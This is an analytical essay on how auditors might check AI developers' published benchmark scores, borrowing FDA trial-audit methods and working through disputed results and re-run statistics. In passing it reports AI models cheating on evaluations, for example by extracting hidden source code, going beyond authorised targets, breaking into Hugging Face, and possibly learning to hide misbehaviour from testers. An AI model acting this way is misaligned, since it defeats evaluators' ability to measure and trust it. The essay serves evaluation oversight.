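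The European Commission has powers that private auditors lack. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the Act, it can demand the documentation and any further information it needs to judge whether a developer complies. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access, which may include source code. On the Act's original timetable, these powers apply from 2 August 2026. They come closest to the FDA's powers, because a public body decides what to examine and the developer can't simply decline. But the Commission has to know what to ask for, and a description of an evaluation may not mention runs the developer abandoned.

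## Whether the FDA's selection signals would catch misreported AI results

Four disputed results from 2025 and 2026 give a rough test of whether signals like the FDA's would lead an auditor to the results that need checking. In three, a score depended on the version of the model, the harness or the scoring rule, and in the fourth OpenAI changed figures it had already published. None is known to involve fabrication, such as the invented patients in the telithromycin study. Outsiders noticed all four, so the signals might do worse on misreported results that nobody has found.

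### Four disputed results

FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research institute. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of them, when most rival models solved about 2 percent. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI tested the released version in April 2025 and got about 10 percent. OpenAI's figure was for a version it hadn't yet released.

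The 15-point gap is too large to be luck. If OpenAI used the 180 problems in the earlier set and Epoch AI used 290 from the later one, the scores have standard errors of about 3.2 and 1.8 percentage points, and the gap is four times the combined standard error. Harder problems could explain only part of it. If the 290 problems included all of the earlier 180, and o3 failed all 110 new ones, its score would have dropped from 25 to 15.5 percent, still above the 10 percent Epoch AI measured. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* states that the institute took no part in OpenAI's runs, and suggests that OpenAI may also have used a more powerful harness or more computing power.

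The second case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 99.9 percent, compared with 7.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The same day, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9 percent with a harness that also preserved its private reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Sol's 7.8 percent came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

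In the third case an outside evaluator produced all the figures. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

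| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It could publish all of them, but OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication and could have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information.

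The last case is OpenAI's announcement of Astra itself. For *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), Forlini compared archived copies of the page and found that five metrics changed within hours of publication. Astra's listed rate of false claims on an internal hallucination test went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent, then back to 4.2. The listed score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the hardest FrontierMath problems went from 87.8 percent to 78, then to 83. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points with the version, harness and run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models.

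### Which signals would have worked

| Result | Best signal | Closest field in the FDA's file | Could an auditor have seen it at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on FrontierMath | A score over ten times those of most rivals | TRTEFFR2 (efficacy) | Yes |
| Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | A different harness for one of the two models compared | IMPDEV (important deviations) | Yes, in a footnote |
| Sol's time horizon | Excluding or rescoring a few attempts changes the result greatly | SAFPOP and EFFPOP (who counts) | Yes, because METR gave all three figures |
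| Astra's announcement | Changes after publication | None | Only with archived copies of the page |

The FDA's usual signals would have done reasonably well, at least on the first three. But an unusually good score is a weak sign of misreporting in a field that moves fast. Most new flagship models beat their rivals on something, and by late 2025 Epoch AI had measured Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 38 percent on the FrontierMath problems where o3 got about 10. An auditor who found a 25 percent score suspicious in 2024 would have been right to ask for a check, but not to assume that no model could score that high.

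The detailed results gave better clues. OpenAI reported that a smaller model, o3-mini, solved over 32 percent of all FrontierMath problems and over 28 percent of those in the hardest tier. When Epoch AI ran o3-mini, it got 11 percent, and a slightly different setting of the model did much better on easy problems than on hard ones. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay from early 2025, takes the similarity of OpenAI's two scores mainly as evidence that some of the hardest problems are easy for an AI. An auditor could also have taken it as a reason to ask how OpenAI ran the test, much as an inspector would ask about patients whose blood pressure barely varies.

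In a comment on that essay, an Epoch AI staff member noted that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini each included two scores, one of 10 percent or less and one of at least 25 percent. The public remembered the higher ones. So OpenAI's announcement of o3 already included a score close to the one Epoch AI got four months later.

Financial interests would have been a less useful signal. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, but this became widely known only after the o3 announcement, when Fortune (2025) and others reported it. Epoch AI conceded in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it hadn't been clear enough about the relationship. The field for financial interests would therefore have been blank in December 2024. Epoch AI also doesn't include a funder's influence among its explanations for the gap.

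Past findings would have helped in 2025, because the gap for o3-mini was public before Epoch AI published its result for o3. The released o3 also did significantly worse on an earlier set of ARC puzzles than the version OpenAI had shown in December, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. But a developer's record applies to everything it reports, so an auditor could use it to decide to spend more time on OpenAI, but not to choose which of OpenAI's 40 published scores to check. Similarly, the type of application can't affect how the FDA ranks the sites within an application, because they all share the same type.

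An auditor could have caught the problem with the Astra comparison by reading two OpenAI pages. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had run in its own harness with two changed settings. About five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that the same settings raised Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games.

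The announcement's small print also includes the rule that each score is the highest at any level of reasoning effort. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6 percent for ARC-AGI-3. In ARC Prize's results, Astra scored 98.6 percent at maximum effort and 99.9 percent one or two settings lower. The best of the six settings is only 1.6 points above their average here, but the rule could matter more on a noisier test. If six equally good settings each have a standard error of 3 points, the highest score will be 3.8 points too high on average, even if no one makes a mistake.

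### Too few peers

The FDA can tell that a site is unusual by comparing it with the trial's other sites. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has 40 rows and compares Astra with at most five other models, one of them OpenAI's own. Thirteen rows have no score for another developer's model, including five of the six alignment rows, which measure whether the model stays within its instructions and reports honestly. The newest model will also often be the best of six, so coming first isn't a warning sign.

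An auditor can partly make up for this by comparing a model's scores on different tests. METR did this for Sol, and doubted that the model was far ahead of its competitors partly because other scores that OpenAI had shared didn't suggest it. Those scores came from the developer, so they were a weaker check than independent ones. Astra had independent scores too. TNW reported that it scored 61 on a broad index run by the firm Artificial Analysis, the same as Sol. Many of OpenAI's own tests, however, showed large gains. Both results can be right, since the tests measure different skills, but an auditor would look first at large gains on tests that only OpenAI had run.

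The teams that run the tests could also be compared with one another as peers. Different teams at OpenAI calculate different metrics and send them to a central group for publication, according to Forlini. If one team's scores rose after every late revision while other teams' scores sometimes rose and sometimes fell, that would be worth asking about. It would take several releases to see such a pattern, because each team produces only a few scores at a time.

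Tests that outsiders run on many models help most. An outside body that tests every model the same way can show that a developer's figure is out of line, as Epoch AI did with o3. But outsiders can't run most of the internal safety tests.

### One mistake in every score

Comparing results with each other can't reveal an error they all share. If a harness miscounts every answer in the same way, all 60 of a developer's results may be wrong and none will stand out. An FDA reviewer faces the same problem when a flaw in the protocol affects every site.

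Test questions can be wrong too. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12, for a total of 42 percent, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Every model had been tested on the same faulty problems, so a ranking of models might have looked sensible.

Checking individual answers can catch errors better than checking scores. Several models gave the same answer to one of the public problems, and Epoch AI's key marked it wrong. Epoch AI had misstated the problem, and the models had correctly solved it as written. When models from different companies agree on an answer that differs from the key, an auditor should check the key. In another case the grader was at fault, so Epoch AI could regrade its saved answers without rerunning the models.

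Re-running one result with a different harness is enough to catch a harness error that affects all 60. Re-running all 60 with the developer's harness would repeat the error. The developer's harness is the right choice if the auditor only wants to know whether the developer did what it described, but checking whether the score is right requires a different one.

A second harness can be the faulty one, though. OpenAI blamed Sol's low scores on ARC Prize's harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. ARC Prize used a plain harness that is the same for everyone because it makes models easier to compare. So when two harnesses give different scores, the auditor learns that the score depends on the harness, but not which score to believe.

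One remedy is to run both models in both harnesses. For ARC-AGI-3, three of the four scores are public. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness and 99.9 percent in the other, and Sol scored 7.8 percent in the standard harness. Nobody seems to have published Sol's score on the same games in the other harness. On the public games, the two settings nearly tripled Sol's score. If they did the same here, Sol would score about 22 percent, and Astra would have a large lead in either harness. That is only a guess, but one run would test it.

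### When the convenient score is low

A developer that reports on a dangerous ability may benefit from a low score. A low score seldom looks unusual, because a strong model that got little help from the testers can score the same as a weak one.

The FDA has faced a similar problem, since sponsors also gain from few adverse events. Site 017 looked suspicious because it had seven adverse events where 80 were expected. An auditor could likewise flag safety scores that are surprisingly good. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so in 48.2 percent of cases and Astra in none. The change may be real, because OpenAI had good reason to train the behaviour away, but an auditor should still want to see the result repeated.

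How much a zero score shows also depends on the number of attempts. On another internal test, of attempts to get around a control, OpenAI reports 0.29 percent for Sol and 0.00 for Astra. The smallest test that can produce 0.29 percent has about 340 attempts, with one failure. At that size, a model exactly as prone to this behaviour as Sol would score zero more than a third of the time, and Astra's true rate could be as high as 0.9 percent. With 10,000 attempts, zero would be strong evidence of a lower rate. Forlini quotes two Stanford researchers who say the number of items was also missing for the hallucination test. The drop from 4.2 to 2 percent could easily be noise with 200 items but probably isn't with 1,000.

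Good behaviour in tests could even become a warning sign. Sol's cheating was easy to see, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR added that it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. A low rate would then deserve the same suspicion as a trial site that reports no minor side effects.

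For tests of ability, closeness to a safety threshold is probably the most useful signal. An auditor should measure the distance in standard errors, calculated with tasks rather than attempts as the unit, as in the invented hacking test. The auditor should also check whether another defensible scoring choice would move the result across the threshold. For Sol's time horizon, it would do so for any threshold between 11.3 and 270 hours. OpenAI's policy doesn't use such a threshold, and METR judged on other grounds that Sol hadn't reached the policy's critical level for AI self-improvement.

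A developer can avoid this signal by testing so weakly that the score falls far below the threshold. A low score should therefore also count as a signal when staff spent little time on elicitation or many attempts ran out of time. But the developer reports the staff time, so the only solid check is for someone else to try harder at elicitation.

### Records and habits the developer controls

The developer also holds the logs, and the few outsiders who can read some of them mostly do so on terms the developer sets.

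Outsiders can take over parts of the work without getting all the records. OpenAI ran its ChatGPT Agent on FrontierMath 16 times and let Epoch AI grade the answers. This removes mistakes in grading and makes it harder to skew a score, but the grader still has to trust that it received every run. Test owners can also keep some questions private. OpenAI has access to only part of FrontierMath, so if a model did far better on that part than on the rest, people would suspect it had seen those problems in training. And anyone can save a dated copy of what a company publishes, which is how Forlini knew about the revisions.

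An auditor who suspects deliberate deception would need to do more than re-run tests from outside. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which several teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, but a team that could only send queries did not.

Developers can also learn the signals. The FDA makes this harder for drug sponsors by keeping secret how it weights them, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming. Secrecy would probably not last as long in AI, because only a handful of companies build frontier models, each releases several a year, and each would see which results the auditor picked. After two or three audits, a company's staff could guess that scores just below a threshold, footnotes about harnesses and large jumps draw attention. They could then adapt without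 falsifying anything, by putting the jump in a different table or dropping the footnote.

Developers can't predict which results an auditor will pick at random. Random selection works best if the developer finalizes its list of results before the auditor draws from it, so that nobody can prepare the selected results in advance. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced visits as an option for embedded assessments, and these would similarly prevent anyone from preparing logs in advance.

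### How many re-runs it takes

Suppose a developer reports 60 results and three are wrong. If an auditor re-runs n of the 60 at random, the chance of including at least one wrong result is 1 − C(57, n)/C(60, n). The last column of the table assumes that re-running a wrong result exposes the error only 80 percent of the time.

| Random re-runs | Chance of catching at least one if re-runs always expose errors | Chance if they do so 80% of the time |
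|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 19% |
| 10 | 43% | 35% |
| 20 | 71% | 61% |
| 30 | 88% | 79% |

If three of a release's 60 results are wrong, re-running ten at random would miss all three errors more often than not. But a developer that kept making errors at that rate would be checked again with every release. Over four releases, the re-runs would catch at least one error 89 percent of the time, assuming a re-run always exposes a wrong result. That may be enough to discourage carelessness, if getting caught has consequences for the company. The FDA can reject a trial's data, but no American agency can do the equivalent to a benchmark score.

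Chance also produces false alarms. If the auditor treats any gap of more than two standard errors as a discrepancy, about 5 percent of correct results will show one. An auditor who re-ran all 60 results would flag about three correct results along with the three wrong ones. The auditor would need a second run or the logs to tell them apart, and should do this before publishing an accusation.

Small errors are hard to detect in any case. An auditor needs about 1,100 tasks to show that a score of 50 percent should have been 47, even if the reported score has no sampling error, and many tests have far fewer. FrontierMath's hardest tier has 41 private problems, so Fable 5.1's fall from 87.8 to 78 percent in OpenAI's table is a difference of four problems. A gap as large as o3's is much easier to detect. With a sample of 100 problems, 10 percent would have been more than three standard errors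 away from 25.

Sampling tasks within a test is also the main way to keep the cost down. Epoch AI did this when technical errors prevented it from running one Chinese model on every problem, and accepted a larger margin of error. Some full re-runs are expensive:

| Run | Cost |
|---|---|
| Astra on ARC-AGI-3, one run | $17,000 to $50,000 |
| Astra on ARC-AGI-3, all six effort settings in both harnesses | About $359,000 |
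| o3 preview on 100 earlier ARC puzzles, with the most computing power | $456,000 |

The last figure comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. A re-run isn't always cheaper than sending an inspector to a clinic. In a message to readers quoted in Marcus's *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop said the foundation spent more than $50,000 trying the released o3 at its highest setting and got results for fewer than half of the tasks, because the model kept timing out. Ten runs at the price of Astra's best standard run would cost about $260,000.

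Re-runs have other advantages over site visits. Nobody has to travel, and an auditor can repeat the test with one setting changed. Most tests probably cost much less to run than ARC-AGI-3, where a model may have to make many moves. But outsiders couldn't repeat OpenAI's o3 test in 2025, because the model OpenAI sold wasn't the one it had announced.

### A mixed design

An auditor can use both signals and lotteries. They could check every result that decides something, such as whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, and divide the remaining re-runs between flagged and unflagged results.

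Suppose four of the 60 results are deciding ones, signals flag 20 of the others, and the remaining 36 look ordinary. The auditor can do 20 re-runs. A mixed design would re-run all four deciding results, ten randomly chosen flagged results, and six randomly chosen ordinary ones. The table compares this design with two simpler ones, assuming re-runs always expose errors.

| Where the three wrong results are | 20 at random from all 60 | All 20 flagged results | Mixed design |
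|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged | 71% | 100% | 89% |
| All ordinary | 71% | 0% | 43% |
| One deciding, two ordinary | 71% | 0% | 100% |

Following the signals alone works best if they are good, but is useless if the developer has learned to avoid them. In these examples, the mixed design is never the worst of the three. It does worse than purely random selection if all the errors are in ordinary results, but this seems acceptable because an error in an unremarkable result that nobody relies on does little harm.

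The three groups have different chances of selection, so the auditor can't simply count errors. If y_i is 1 when result i turns out to be wrong and 0 otherwise, and π_i is the chance that the auditor would select it, the estimated number of wrong results is

Σ y_i / π_i

where the sum runs over the results that the auditor re-ran. A deciding result has a π of 1. A flagged one has 10/20, so each error found there counts as two. An ordinary one has 6/36, so each error counts as six.

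Suppose the auditor finds errors in one of the four deciding results, four of the ten flagged results and none of the six ordinary ones. The raw error rate is five in 20, or 25 percent. Weighting each error by the number of results its re-run represents gives 1 + 4 × 2 + 0 × 6 = 9 errors among 60, or 15 percent. The raw rate is too high because the auditor re-ran a larger share of the results that were more likely to be wrong.

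The estimate is still very rough. Finding no error in six ordinary results is compatible with as many as 13 errors among the 36. Over ten releases, the auditor would re-run 60 ordinary results, and if none was wrong, the error rate among ordinary results would probably be below 5 percent. That assumes the developer's habits stay the same for ten releases, which they may not in AI. Pooling results from several developers would be quicker but would hide differences between them.

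The auditor has to set the flags and record each result's chance of selection before drawing the sample. If the auditor then swaps a dull result for a more interesting one, the weights will be wrong. A tip from an employee should lead to an extra check outside the sample, and the auditor should leave that check's result out of the estimate.

Decisive results need more checking than a single re-run. Re-running Sol's evaluation under METR's usual rule would have given a figure near 11 hours, but it would not have resolved the doubt, which was about the rule itself. The auditor would have to score the result under each reasonable rule, use more than one harness, and read the transcripts of excluded attempts. Four such checks could easily take more staff time than the other 16 re-runs combined.

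The weights also apply only to results on the developer's list. A run that the developer abandoned and never reported cannot be selected, so no weight can bring it into the estimate.
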